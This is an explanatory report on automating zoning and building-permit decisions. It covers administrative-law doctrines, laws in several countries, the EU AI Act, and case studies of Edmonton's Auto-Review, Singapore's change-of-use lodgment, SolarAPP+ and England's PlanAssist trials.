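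In *Lavender* (1970), a planning case, the housing minister lacked that willingness. A company wanted to dig sand and gravel from farmland, and he dismissed its appeal under his policy of refusing such proposals whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed his decision because he had in effect let the other minister make it. A head of planning who told staff to follow the software whenever it recommended refusal would be open to the same criticism. The 2026 Regulations strengthen that criticism because they protect the officer's discretion.

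An officer's habit of always following the tool is harder to challenge than a manager's instruction to follow it, because a refused applicant will have one signed report and no direct evidence of how the officer reached her conclusion. Fettering of discretion also has little to do with decisions that are bound by rules. An officer who must approve every compliant building has no discretion for the software to restrict, although the law may still require her, and not a machine, to issue the approval.

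### Hearing the evidence and making up one's mind

"The one who decides must hear" is a famous rule of American administrative law. It comes from *Morgan v. United States* (1936), in which firms that sold livestock on commission in Kansas City challenged maximum rates set by the Secretary of Agriculture. They alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and had relied on conversations with his staff. The statute required a full hearing, and the Supreme Court held that the official responsible for the decision must consider the evidence himself.

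The decision-maker could "hear" a case without sitting through every session. The Court allowed assistants to collect, sift and analyse evidence, as long as the decision-maker then considered it. A zoning board could therefore use software to organise the letters about a variance, but if the law gave the applicant a hearing, its members could not base their vote only on a recommendation. State courts decide how far the principle applies to their boards. It has little bearing on rule-bound permits, for which the applicant usually has no hearing.

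The rule is also hard to enforce. When the same dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the justices said that lawyers should not have questioned the Secretary about how he had reached his decision. Since then, courts have generally been reluctant to allow such questioning without strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour. A board member who read nothing may have broken the rule in *Morgan*, but an applicant will struggle to prove it unless the member admits it or the records show it. Software logs could help, since they may show that a member never opened the file.

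An Australian case raises the more basic problem of whether a decision was made at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer had entered information into a computer system that generated a template letter. The letter appeared to accept about A$839,000 as full settlement of a taxpayer's debt, including interest. He paid that amount, but the tax office later demanded more interest and said that nobody had decided to waive it.

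The Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but the officer had not gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must adapt to automation. He was troubled that an authority could send someone a clear letter and then deny having decided anything.

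The majority in *Pintarich* treated human thought as central to decision-making, but their approach protected the authority and left the taxpayer still owing the money. Suppose a planning system in Australia issues an approval that no officer has considered, and the owner starts building. If a court followed *Pintarich*, the council might be able to say that it had never granted permission. The position is less clear if an officer deliberately signs the approval without reading it. She intends to approve the application, which is more than the tax officer intended, but she may have reached no conclusion about the proposal. The ruling also concerned a federal tax power, so a court would first have to ask whether the state's planning law uses "decision" in the same sense.

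English planning puts more weight on the notice itself. In 2021, staff testing software for Swale Borough Council in Kent accidentally published five decision notices containing dummy text, one of which refused an application because the proposal was "whack". Although nobody had meant to decide any of the five cases, the council received legal advice that the notices were binding until a court quashed them. This was advice, not a judgment, but it suggests that in England, unlike in *Pintarich*, a notice that nobody intended may in practice have to be treated as a decision until it is quashed.

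### Laws that let software decide

Legislatures can avoid these arguments by saying that a computer may decide. The UK Parliament did this for welfare benefits in section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which allows a computer to make decisions if an officer is responsible for operating it. English planning legislation has no general provision of this kind. This makes it harder to argue that Parliament assumed automated planning decisions were already allowed, though it does not prove that every such decision would be unlawful.

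Sweden has gone further. Its Administrative Procedure Act has recognised automated decisions since 2018, but the Local Government Act let municipal committees delegate decisions only to listed people and bodies, which did not include software. An amendment in force since 1 July 2022 removed this obstacle, with exceptions mainly for public procurement.

The amendment appears to cover building permits, because municipal committees are responsible for issuing them and it does not exclude them. It allows automation but does not require it. A committee could automate the permit for a simple garage that fits the local plan, but would find it harder to automate a judgement about whether a new building suits its surroundings. Swedish committees cannot delegate matters of principle or major importance even to their staff, so it would be strange if they could give those cases to a computer.

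Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act permits a fully automated administrative act only if another legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor room for evaluative judgement. The German states run building control and have their own procedural laws, many of which follow the federal wording. The German approach matches the difference between rule-bound and discretionary zoning decisions more closely than Sweden's does. It also creates a new ground for legal dispute, because a standard that looks like a simple measurement may require judgement.

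Australia will soon take a different approach by requiring disclosure whether or not a person makes the final decision. From 10 December 2026, federal agencies and larger businesses must say in their privacy policies if a computer program uses personal information to make a significant decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one. According to Piper Alderman's *When The Machine Decides* (2026), the regulator would include staff using an AI chat tool to draft performance assessments that determine promotions. An AI-drafted planning officer's report is very similar. However, the duty applies to federal agencies and businesses, while the councils that decide most Australian planning applications operate under state law. The duty also gives people information about the software but no right to a human decision.

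### Zoning and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the sensitive uses, which include recruitment, education, policing, migration and access to essential public services, but not zoning or building permits.

The closest entry covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services. It concerns assistance such as healthcare and social security, whereas a zoning tool evaluates a proposal, though someone could argue that a permit gives access to housing. Another entry covers AI that helps judicial authorities research or interpret facts and law, so a court hearing a planning appeal could be using a high-risk system even if the planning department was not. Combining a zoning tool with another function, such as deciding who qualifies for housing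 support, could also change its classification.

Ordinary zoning software is not on the list, so the Act's human oversight requirements in Article 14 and the right in Article 86 to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions do not apply to it. The Act does not cover some simple checkers at all, because its definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only carry out rules written by people. A program that compares 210 square metres with a limit of 200 is probably not AI under that definition. A language model that reads the drawings is AI, whether or not it is high-risk.

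The provider of a chatbot for applicants must still design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Article 50 also requires organisations to disclose that text is AI-generated when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. It is debatable whether this duty covers an officer report. If it does, a council that publishes a report nobody has read could not rely on the exception for human review.

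The original AI Act also required organisations using AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. The European Commission later proposed softening that duty as part of a wider package. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* notes that the AI part of the package was adopted on 29 June 2026, so the 2024 wording is no longer a reliable guide for councils. The GDPR and national administrative law apply to zoning tools however the AI Act classifies their risk, and for most of these tools they impose the more important limits. The AI Act does not apply to English councils deciding English applications.

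### A signed but unread report under each test

Suppose a tool writes a report recommending refusal, and an authorised officer signs it without reading it. In the table, the report passes if the law would accept the refusal as a decision properly made by a person.

| Test | What triggers it | Would the report pass? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on an individual | No, if the decision rests on her personal data. A company cannot use this test |
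| SCHUFA | A recipient draws strongly on an automated score about a person | Probably not if the tool evaluates the applicant. Unclear if it evaluates only the building |
| UK 2025 Act | A significant decision about an individual, based at least partly on personal data | No, on the regulator's draft criteria. The council may still automate if it provides the safeguards |
| Unauthorised delegation | A statute gives the power to a particular person or body | It looks valid on paper, but is open to challenge if evidence shows that the software made the choice |
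| Fettering discretion | The authority could lawfully reach more than one result | No, if she would follow any recommendation, though one file will rarely prove this |
| *Morgan* | American law requires a hearing before the decision | No, but courts seldom let applicants question officials about their reasoning |
| *Pintarich* | An Australian court must determine whether a decision exists | Doubtful, because she meant to refuse but may have reached no conclusion about the proposal |
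| Swedish Local Government Act | A municipal committee authorises automated decisions | It does not need to, since the law allows a decision without a person |
| EU AI Act | The system's use is on the high-risk list | The Act sets no such test for ordinary zoning tools |

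## Where software output takes effect without a planner

Some authorities no longer require an officer's signature or a planner's review before software grants permission. An application that meets coded rules is approved at once. Edmonton, in Canada, issues permits for many new houses this way, and Singapore approves some changes of use. In the United States, a platform called SolarAPP+ issues building permits for rooftop solar panels in the same way. These permits cover construction safety, not zoning, but the platform's developer has published several years of results.

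All three systems automate only approvals. An application that does not qualify goes to staff or through the ordinary process, so an applicant whose project is wrongly failed waits longer and may pay a higher fee. A mistaken approval is more serious because someone has to discover it after the permit is issued, when work may already have started.

### Edmonton's house permits

Edmonton's Auto-Review system issues development permits, the city's zoning approvals. According to the City of Edmonton's *Urban Form Business Transformation*, applicants enter project details and the software checks them against the zoning bylaw. The City tested it with home builders for six months and launched it in full in September 2024. It covers detached and semi-detached houses in one residential zone, and only in developing areas, where most land has not been built on before.

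The City of Edmonton's *Application Requirements for House Permits* excludes multi-unit housing, lots within the top of a bank and "reduced setback" schemes, which put a building closer to the boundary than usual. Applications that do not qualify go to a planner, who takes them in the order they arrive. Planners therefore probably handle many of the cases that need judgement.

Applicants confirm that their entries are accurate and complete, and the City of Edmonton bases its decision on those entries. Applicants must also upload drawings, but nobody seems to compare these with the entries before the permit is issued unless the City picks the application for an audit. If every entry passes, the permit arrives by email within a few minutes, with a report listing the entries. The City has promoted this as artificial intelligence, although coded rules would be enough to compare typed figures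 with fixed limits, without any machine learning.

When applicants type in the figures themselves, the software cannot misread a drawing, but the applicants can make the same mistakes. An Edmonton applicant who counted an open porch, as the software did in the earlier example, could fail the check even though her house complies. If she left out an enclosed porch, which counts, she could get a permit for a house that is too large.

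The form also flags errors immediately. Edmonton's branch manager for development services told CTV News, in *City of Edmonton introduces online tool*, that applicants previously waited four or five days for a planner to find a mistake. Instant feedback helps builders correct their designs, but it also shows a careless or dishonest builder which number to change, and the altered number will pass even if the drawing stays the same.

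The City's main protection against this is its random audit. According to the Municipal Information Network's *Edmonton first Canadian municipality to introduce automated development permits*, an application that meets the requirements gets its permit immediately unless the City selects it for audit. Staff check only the audited applications before the permits go out, so the rest are automated decisions. After the check, staff can issue the permit, correct the entries and issue it with a revised report, or have a planner contact the applicant.

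The City of Edmonton (2025) counted about 794 permits that went through automated review from September to December 2024, or roughly 200 a month. The total does not separate audited applications from the others and excludes those the tool sent to a planner, so it shows neither the override rate nor the share of applications sent to planners.

How well random audits protect against errors depends heavily on how many the City carries out. If 3% of those 794 permits, or about 24, rested on a wrong entry and staff audited 5% of applications, they could expect to find about one of the 24. But random audits, unlike checks of only suspicious cases, would also let the City estimate the error rate across all applications from the share of audits that find an error. With only 40 audits the estimate would be rough, but it would improve every year, and the City could publish it.

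Once the City has issued a permit, it overrides that decision by cancelling the permit. The City tells applicants that a permit based on incorrect information is invalid, and that it may treat the permit as invalid from the day of issue even if the applicant did not know about the mistake. It accepts no liability for the resulting costs. It can also cancel a permit it issued because of a "material error", which the wording does not limit to the applicant's errors. An owner who filled in the form correctly might therefore still lose her permit because the City had coded a rule wrongly.

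Cancellation can be expensive because construction may begin soon after approval. An applicant can also request an automated permit for the footings and foundation and start building at once. If a planner finds before approval that a house is too close to the boundary, the builder has to redraw the plans, but if staff find the error a week after an automatic approval, the builder may already have poured the concrete. Staff may then be reluctant to cancel the approval, even though the error is just as clear.

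The City reports that development permits on greenfield land took an average of 14 days in 2024, and that Auto-Review can cut this to one day. It had already automated permits for simple decks in 2022, which it says saves more than 750 applicants a year three to six weeks each. These are the City's own figures, but it is easy to believe that automatic permits arrive sooner than manual ones.

Auto-Review cannot explain most of the fall in Edmonton's approval times, because it shortens a step that took about two weeks and applies to only some new houses. Storeys, a Canadian property publication, reports that approval times fell from ten months to three between two industry benchmarking studies, and that a building industry representative largely credits AI. Edmonton also adopted a simpler zoning bylaw in January 2024, which may have mattered more.

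Elsewhere in the process, the City uses an AI model to send inspectors to high-risk new houses first. Those inspectors check things such as structure, wiring and plumbing, so a house can pass their inspections and still break a zoning rule.

### Singapore's changes of use

In Singapore, a national agency, the Urban Redevelopment Authority (URA), makes planning decisions instead of local councils. It lets some businesses "lodge" a change of use instead of applying for permission. *Change of Use Approval*, a government guide on GoBusiness, describes this as instant approval at a lower cost than an ordinary application. The property website 99.co reported in *Government to ease commercial spaces change of use process* that an ordinary application took about two weeks and cost S$500 for premises in certain business parks and community centres.

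The scheme covers the ground floor of many shophouses, which are terraced buildings fronting a covered public walkway. In commercial zones, the tenant of a suitable unit can lodge its conversion into a gym, pet shop, laundromat, commercial school or community facility. An office also qualifies, except where URA wants livelier uses at street level. Upper floors, conserved buildings in the historic conservation areas, and national monuments do not qualify.

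URA attaches 12 conditions. Software could check some of them against existing records, such as whether the unit already has permanent approval for commercial use. Others depend on what the business tells URA, for example that it has the owner's written consent and has not already started the new use. One condition is that the change must not cause "any nuisance, annoyance or inconvenience" to surrounding users. No measurement can establish this before a gym opens, so the tenant has to predict it.

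Software probably does not decide these cases in the legal sense. A notification under the *Planning Act*, as published by Singapore Statutes Online, authorises the listed changes of use, subject to conditions that include lodging the plans and documents. The government therefore decided in advance that a laundromat is acceptable in this kind of unit, and the online system records that someone has claimed the permission. English permitted development rights work in a similar way. For the tenant, the effect is the same as if the decision were automated.

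Because the permission is conditional, a business that breaks the conditions presumably loses its protection, and URA can take enforcement action as it would against any unauthorised use. URA can also narrow the scheme for everyone. In *Revisions to the Plan Lodgment Scheme* (2015), it removed showrooms, childcare centres, industrial canteens and workers' dormitories on industrial sites from the scheme, and introduced a two-year validity period for new proposals. Removing a use is blunter than an override, because every later proposal for that use must go through the ordinary process, even if it would have caused no trouble, but it is practical for an authority that does not examine each case. URA's conditions include no figures on how many businesses lodge a change or later break a condition, so they cannot be used to judge how well self-certification works.

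### Solar permits in the United States

The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), a US government laboratory, developed SolarAPP+ with local governments and industry and launched it in 2021. A non-profit foundation took over the platform in December 2024, according to NREL. *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2023 Data)* (Cook, Akar and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A contractor enters a system's specifications, and the software checks them against building and electrical codes and immediately approves a compliant design. Where a local government still takes applications by post, by email or in person, SolarAPP+ collects the fee and issues the permit. Elsewhere, the contractor uploads the approved plans to the local government's own permitting system, which issues the permit at once.

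SolarAPP+'s *SolarAPP PV Eligibility* (2025) limits the service to new rooftop solar systems on existing homes. A licensed contractor must install them, each home needs its own electricity meter, and the panels may not exceed a maximum voltage. SolarAPP+ directs projects with ground-mounted panels, and those on apartment blocks or commercial buildings, to the local government's traditional process.

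The software verifies only part of what it approves. According to SolarAPP+'s *Technical FAQ*, it looks up the ratings of panels, batteries and inverters in a state database. For details that usually appear only in installation manuals, it relies on the contractor's promise to follow the manufacturer's instructions. SolarAPP+'s *How is the location of the solar system identified* adds that contractors do not have to provide a site plan, even though the panels must leave clear strips and pathways on the roof for firefighters. The software gives the contractor the rules for these clearances, which are the closest equivalent to a zoning setback, but does not measure them on a drawing. An inspector checks the finished roof.

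That inspection is the override, and the inspector does it with a checklist generated from the approved design. In SolarAPP+'s sample *Inspection Checklist*, a breaker or fuse whose rating differs from the list is a valid reason to fail the installation. The inspector does not have to work out what the design should have been. But a checklist based on the contractor's entries is better at revealing departures from the design than faults in the design itself.

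Contractors submitted 18,906 projects through the platform in 2023 and 37,393 in 2024, according to *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2024 Data)* (2026) by NLR, the same laboratory under its new name. In both years, about 43% of permits in the participating areas studied came through SolarAPP+. The other 57% includes permits from contractors who never tried the platform, so it does not measure how often the software diverted projects to staff.

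Cook and colleagues found that the median review time in 2023 was zero days for automatic permits and seven business days for traditional ones. The laboratory estimates that automation saved local governments about 15,400 hours of staff time that year and 18,400 in 2024. For the 2023 figure, it assumed that a manual review takes 25 to 60 minutes, a range that came from local governments.

The evidence on quality is less clear. NREL reported that SolarAPP+ projects failed inspection about 29% less often than others in 2022. In 2023, however, 35% of panel-only SolarAPP+ projects across 11 local governments failed at least one inspection, compared with 29% of traditional projects. Phoenix, the platform's heaviest user, largely accounts for this difference. Without Phoenix, the rates were 23% for SolarAPP+ and 26% for traditional projects.

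None of these comparisons controls for differences between contractors, as Cook and colleagues acknowledge. Better contractors might prefer the platform in one city and worse ones in another, which could make automatic approval look safer or riskier than it is. Systems with batteries also grew from about a quarter of SolarAPP+ projects in 2023 to almost three-quarters in 2024, but the 2023 comparison for such systems included only 156 SolarAPP+ inspections.

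A failed inspection also does not usually mean that the software was wrong. Of the failures with a known reason, about 78% involved poor workmanship, which no plan review would have prevented, and about 13% involved problems such as nobody being at home. In 17%, the installation did not match the approved plan or the checklist was not on site. Some failures had more than one cause. To measure the software's accuracy, someone would have to give experienced reviewers a sample of approved designs and count how many they would have rejected.

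SolarAPP+ is good evidence that software can issue many permits without an obvious rise in failed inspections. The result applies only in part to zoning, because a rooftop system gets a final inspection and its faults are comparatively cheap to fix. Cook and colleagues estimate that resolving a failed inspection costs around $200, assuming eight hours of work. A new house built a metre too close to the boundary cannot be corrected in a day.

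### Milton Keynes and the difficulty of reading drawings

Edmonton and SolarAPP+ avoid relying on software to interpret drawings. Milton Keynes council in England had a more ambitious plan. *Planning decision-making by AI on the horizon* (2018), a Royal Institute of British Architects article, reported that the council hoped AI would handle householder permitted development applications completely, including the decision, from early 2019. The council also planned one AI system to answer enquiries and another to validate applications, and it had a government innovation grant.

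Brett Leahy, the chief planner, saw no reason why AI should not carry out permitted development assessments, because he considered them purely technical. This is a good argument for a certificate confirming that a rear extension stays within the limits on depth and height. It is weaker for applications in which the council has to approve certain details. If a neighbour objects to one of the larger rear extensions, for instance, the council must consider how it would affect the homes next door. Even the simplest cases would raise the question of whether the law allows software to decide them.

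Leahy reported that in the trials the AI was better at validating major applications than householder ones, because large developers submit documents and drawings in standard formats while homeowners' submissions vary widely. The applications with the simplest rules therefore had the least predictable documents. Edmonton addressed this with a form on which applicants enter the measurements directly. It works best for professional builders, who submit applications for many similar houses and know what "site coverage" means.

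### Pre-checks before staff decide

Other authorities use software to screen applications and leave the decision to staff. Los Angeles offers people rebuilding after the January 2025 fires a tool from the Australian company Archistar to find problems in their plans before submitting them. Honolulu uses CivCheck to screen building plans, and South Australia has been testing AI checks on housing applications.

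In New South Wales, the state government gave 16 councils more than A$2.7 million to try AI in planning, according to IDM's *Blacktown Council deploys AI assistant for Development Applications*. Blacktown, in western Sydney, used its grant for a digital assistant called DAISY, built with a consultancy. It explains planning controls, identifies the documents an applicant needs and checks basic requirements. More than 80% of the council's applications come from individual residents, many of whom have probably never applied before. The mayor emphasised that DAISY does not replace staff or their decisions, and described fewer delays as the tool's aim, not as a measured result.

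A tool like DAISY has little power to stop anyone. Residents use it on the council's website and then lodge the application through a separate state portal, so a person who disagrees with its advice can apparently ignore it. The council cannot ignore a legal requirement, and would still have to return an application that lacked a compulsory document. The main danger is that a wrong answer leads a resident to give up on a lawful project. The council may never hear about such a case, and it will not appear in any count of overrides.

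If an applicant has to pass the check before she can submit, the result becomes a screening output. A false failure then prevents staff from seeing the application that would have shown them the software's mistake. An authority can largely avoid this by accepting failed applications with the report attached. Edmonton does something similar when it redirects ineligible projects to a planner. The applicant waits longer, but a person can still approve the project.

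Staff can normally disregard a pre-check, since its result has no legal force. They are more likely to do so if they still review much of the application themselves. The City of Burnaby (2024), near Vancouver, announced that new software "replaces a lengthy process" in which staff checked applications line by line against the zoning requirements. The software saves time only if staff stop doing most of that work. An officer who has not measured the house has little reason to doubt a result unless it looks absurd.

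False passes and false failures are therefore worth counting separately. Suppose a tool checks 100 plans, 20 of which break a rule, and gets 90 right. If all ten mistakes are false failures, staff will see warnings on ten compliant plans and can clear them. If all ten are false passes, the tool will mark half of the plans that break a rule as compliant. A vendor could advertise 90% accuracy in either case. A city buying such software should ask for both error rates on its own past applications, with experienced planners establishing the correct answers.

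### Who turns the ordinance into code

Before software can check compliance with an ordinance, someone has to translate the ordinance into instructions that specify exactly what to measure. MAV advises councils to identify which planning provisions are clear enough for "if this, then that" rules. Many provisions that look clear turn out to be ambiguous when someone tries to write the instruction.

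Suppose, for example, that an ordinance limits houses to ten metres in height and an owner wants to build on a slope. The ground is 100 metres above a fixed reference level at the front of the house and 97 metres at the back, where a basement opens onto the garden. The roof reaches 109 metres at its peak and 107.5 metres halfway up its slope. If the ordinance does not state where to measure from and to, the house's height can be measured in at least six ways.

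| Measured from | To the roof's midpoint | To the roof's highest point |
|---|---|---|
| Ground at the front | 7.5 m, complies | 9 m, complies |
| Average of front and back | 9 m, complies | 10.5 m, too high |
| Ground at the back | 10.5 m, too high | 12 m, too high |

The house complies on three of the measurements and breaks the limit on the other three. Defining height as the distance above "average ground level" rules out some of these measurements but leaves open whether to use the ground before or after construction. If the owner piles a metre of soil against the back wall, the average rises to 99 metres. The highest point of the roof is then exactly ten metres above that average, so the house complies even though the roof is no lower.

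Edmonton's older drawing standards left room for a planner to judge how to measure height on a sloping site. The city asked for the height from the main floor to both the midpoint and the highest point of the roof, and for additional ground levels if the house had a walkout basement. With these figures, a planner could work out more than one height and consider which one the rule refers to. A program needs either one formula or an instruction to send sloping sites to a person.

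When a planner interprets an unclear rule, the interpretation applies to one house, and the owner can argue for a different reading. A programmer or vendor who chooses the formula settles the question for every house that goes through the system, perhaps without realising there was a choice. Under the UK data protection regulator's approach to fixed rules, the ten-metre limit would count as the council's own decision, but the council adopted only the number. If somebody else chose the method of measurement, that person determined whether the house on the slope could go ahead.

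When software applies the rule, two neighbours with identical houses get the same answer, which they might not get from two planners, and they can find out the rule in advance if the authority publishes it. Correcting one formula is also easier than changing the habits of a whole department. The council's lawyers and planners should therefore approve the formula before anyone codes it, and the council should amend the ordinance if the choice of formula amounts to a new policy.

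Width can be ambiguous too. An earlier version of the City of Edmonton's *Application Requirements for House Permits* required a lot's width at its zone's setback, while a later version requires the width nine metres from the front boundary. The two widths are the same on a rectangular lot. But if a lot is eight metres wide at the street and widens by 20 centimetres for each metre of depth, it is 8.9 metres wide at a setback of 4.5 metres and 9.8 metres wide nine metres back. The City's wording does not show whether automation influenced the change. A fixed distance is easier to put on a form because the applicant does not have to know which setback applies.

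Local governments sometimes change their rules to suit the software. Edmonton built Auto-Review on a new bylaw with simpler regulations, and RIBA reported in 2018 that Southwark, a London borough, was considering rewriting local policies to work with its algorithms. SolarAPP+ creates outside pressure to change local rules because it follows national model codes. Cook and colleagues list conflicts with local building, electrical, fire or zoning codes among the most common reasons for delays in adopting the platform. A city with an unusual local rule may have to drop it, ask the platform's developer to accommodate it, or keep reviewing the affected projects by hand. Dropping the rule may be sensible, but it is a policy decision even when IT staff propose it.

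Some of the discretion stays with people other than those who write the code. Singapore's nuisance condition leaves the initial judgement to the business, and SolarAPP+ leaves roof clearances to the contractor and then the inspector. Whoever decides which cases are eligible also has a great deal of influence. Edmonton kept reduced setbacks out of Auto-Review so that a planner would continue to judge them.

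Software errors that make the check too strict are easier to find than those that make it too generous. In Edmonton, a builder whose compliant house fails the check has reason to complain, and the application goes to a planner who can notice that the formula is wrong. If the formula is too generous, builders have nothing to complain about, and each approval looks like a success. Testing with home builders, as Edmonton did, is therefore more likely to reveal errors of the first kind. To find the others, staff would have to measure some of the approved houses without using the same formula, or a neighbour would have to notice that a house is taller than the ordinance allows.

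## Recommendations a planner must sign: the English trials

Councils in England are testing PlanAssist, a tool that reads the plans, photographs and letters submitted with a householder application, whereas Edmonton's software avoids reading drawings. PlanAssist drafts a report and recommends a decision, and an officer must approve the report before the council decides. Google DeepMind built the tool with Google Cloud and the British AI company Faculty for England's housing ministry, MHCLG. It was originally called Augmented Planning Decisions.

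The UK government's *Building better planning* dates the tender to November 2025 and the contract to February 2026. The contract is worth £8.2 million, according to the UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times*. Bidders had to build a working prototype for planners and other experts to assess, according to MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026). Trials began in early May in three volunteer councils: Barnet and Camden in London, and largely rural Dorset.

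Ministers chose householder applications because they are numerous and mostly simple. The government says they make up 69% of all planning applications, but they made up 49% of decisions in its statistics for January to March 2026. The two figures may cover different things. MHCLG also says they make up around 70% of a planning officer's workload, which is harder to believe because a loft conversion takes far less time to assess than a housing estate. If their share of the workload is much lower, the tool will free less time for large schemes than the ministry hopes.

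### How an application moves through PlanAssist

In the earlier example, the owner wants a five-metre rear extension where the plan allows four, and the house next door already extends as far. The owner sends a form, drawings and some photographs. PlanAssist runs on Gemini, Google's large language model. Maltby and Leow (2026), who both work for Faculty, describe PlanAssist in *How we’re building AI to help fix the English planning system* as a team of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision.

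The tool first checks that the owner has sent everything the council needs, according to *Un 58 % menos de tiempo*, an article on the Spanish news site OKDiario. It then extracts the main facts about the site and shows them to the officer on one screen, along with any gaps. The government says the tool also "triages" applications, but has not explained in its announcements what the categories are or what happens to applications in each. It is therefore unclear whether a label could lead an officer to scrutinise a case less.

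The next step is to search for site constraints, such as heritage controls and protected trees. The results depend on the data councils have published, which is patchy. A second government tool, Extract, could fill some of the gaps. It uses AI to turn old planning documents and maps, some with handwritten notes, into digital data. Every council in England has had access to it since June. The government wants to use it to help publish national datasets of conservation areas, protected trees and article 4 directions, which remove permitted development rights in a particular area. But if Extract put a conservation area's boundary on the wrong side of the street, and nobody at the council noticed, a later search could miss the constraint.

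PlanAssist then compares the proposal with national and local policies. Larter and Thacker (2026), writing on behalf of Google DeepMind in *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning*, say that it gives exact citations for the officer to verify. Maltby and Leow add that she can click on each part of the analysis to see what information the tool used. For the extension, she could open the policy, confirm the four-metre limit and look at the drawing that shows a depth of five metres. This is an advantage over a bare score. The citations are less useful if the tool has overlooked a policy, because there is nothing to click. They are also less useful if the policy says that an extension must respect the character of the street, because the officer can confirm that the quotation is accurate and still disagree about what it requires.

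The tool also summarises comments from neighbours and from the specialists the council consults. Maltby and Leow say that councils now receive more complaints than ever, and that AI tools generate some of them. One language model may therefore be condensing text that another has padded out. A summary is useful if 30 neighbours send long letters making the same point, though it may still leave something out.

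After these steps, PlanAssist writes a first draft of the officer report, with reasons and proposed conditions. It recommends that the council approve the application, approve it with conditions or refuse it. The officer can add to the draft, change its reasoning or overrule the recommendation. In many councils, a case officer writes the report and a senior colleague with delegated authority signs the decision. The senior officer gives the application a second review, but may not know which parts of the report came from the case officer and which came from the software.

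Finally, the tool keeps a record of its work at every step, which Larter and Thacker call an audit trail. If the owner complains, the council could find out whether the tool used her latest drawings or an earlier version. Larter and Thacker also say the record creates a "clear chain of thought". That claim calls for more caution, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that does not describe how it reached its answer. The record is also limited evidence of the officer's own work, because a log of the officer's edits would show what she changed but not whether she read the rest.

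### Who decides when the software recommends

In its June blog post, MHCLG wrote that "the planning officer remains the key decision maker". The post described a tool that finds policies, flags constraints and helps officers decide, but did not mention a recommendation to approve or refuse. The press release of the same week promised officers "an initial assessment they can consider".

The Financial Times had been more direct, reporting in May 2026 that the tool recommends approval or refusal. AI Directory's *English councils trial Google AI tool planning decisions* gave the same description, citing people familiar with the project. The ministry's own summary of press reports, *Coverage of AI planning tools announcement* (MHCLG, 2026), notes that The Telegraph said the tool would suggest decisions on routine applications. Maltby and Leow, who work for the company that helped to build the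 tool, confirm that it recommends an outcome. An image published with GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026) shows a householder application form under a green stamp that reads "PlanAssist Recommended Approval - for planner review".

The ministry's statement and the press reports can both be true. The officer has the formal authority and the software suggests one option, which puts the arrangement at level 4 on the ten-level automation scale. But the software also drafts the reasons, so an officer who agrees with the suggestion has little left to do except sign, which brings the arrangement close to level 5.

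The ministry's account of how the work divides is harder to accept. MHCLG calls the tool's share "administrative work" and says that balancing competing considerations "remains with the officer". But in a discretionary system, recommending refusal of the five-metre extension requires some view of how much the extra metre matters. If the tool treats every breach of policy as a reason to refuse, it will recommend refusal here, and the officer will have to notice that the house next door already extends as far. If the tool takes the neighbouring house into account and recommends approval, it has done some of the balancing itself. The officer can do the balancing herself in either case, but she starts from a written argument for approval or refusal.

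This does not make the recommendation improper, since junior planners have always drafted reports with recommendations for someone else to sign. A senior officer who knows that a colleague tends to be strict about extensions can allow for it. To do the same with PlanAssist, she would need to learn its tendencies, and MHCLG expects the prototype to change significantly during testing. An officer who has learned to trust one version's depth measurements may have less reason to trust the next version's.

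### What the trial figures measure

The government announced the first results on 30 October 2026. OKDiario reports that PlanAssist cut the time officers spent assessing householder applications by 58% in Barnet, Camden and Dorset. The next day, Google DeepMind added that officers had approved more than 70% of the tool's reports without changes.

The first figure is ambiguous. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026), posted in October, puts the reduction at "up to 58%", but OKDiario points out that the company also gave 58% as an average. If the three councils had saved 30%, 45% and 58%, for example, the maximum would be 58% but the average only about 44%. GadgetBond's summary of the trials reports 58% without saying whether it is a maximum or an average.

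Even an average of 58% would apply only to assessment tasks. Suppose an officer spends five hours on an application, three on assessment and two on a site visit and telephone calls. Cutting the assessment time by 58% saves about an hour and three-quarters, or 35% of the total. The applicant might not notice if the application spends most of the eight weeks in a queue, though the queue should shorten if every case takes less work.

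Neither the government nor Google DeepMind has said how many applications the trials covered or how the saving was measured, according to OKDiario. They have also not published the number of errors, and no independent evaluation has been published. The announced figures do not include how often officers reversed a recommendation, so outsiders cannot calculate the override rate. Google's *Scaling the UK government’s AI vision* describes the results of the alpha phase, the first stage of testing, as "early and experimental".

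Without these details, the 58% could mean several things. Officers in the three councils had volunteered their departments' time and may have been unusually keen on the tool. If the trials used mostly simple applications, the saving may not carry over to an application for a house in a conservation area with twenty objectors. Nothing of value is lost if officers no longer have to search for policies and type out the site history, but the council loses a check if they stop measuring the drawings. A breakdown of the time by task would help to show where the saving came from.

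The 70% figure measures how many reports officers accepted, not how many were accurate. Suppose two councils each receive 100 draft reports and approve 70 unchanged, so both report a figure of 70%. In the first, officers check every measurement and find nothing wrong with those 70. In the second, officers sign the 70 without opening the drawings, and ten contain a serious mistake.

It would be just as wrong to conclude that officers were rubber-stamping the drafts. An officer who would have rejected a bad draft may read a good one carefully, agree with all of it and rightly leave it unchanged. Changes don't prove independent judgement either. An officer who would never question a recommendation may still correct the spelling of a street name, and her report presumably counts as changed.

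The figure also combines the wording of a report with its conclusion, and agreement on the conclusion alone would be weak evidence that the tool works well. Councils granted 91% of householder applications in January to March 2026, so a program that always recommended approval would have matched 91% of their decisions. The useful cases for judging PlanAssist are therefore the few applications that deserve refusal and those where the tool recommends refusal and the officer disagrees. A council could have very few of either in a trial of a few months.

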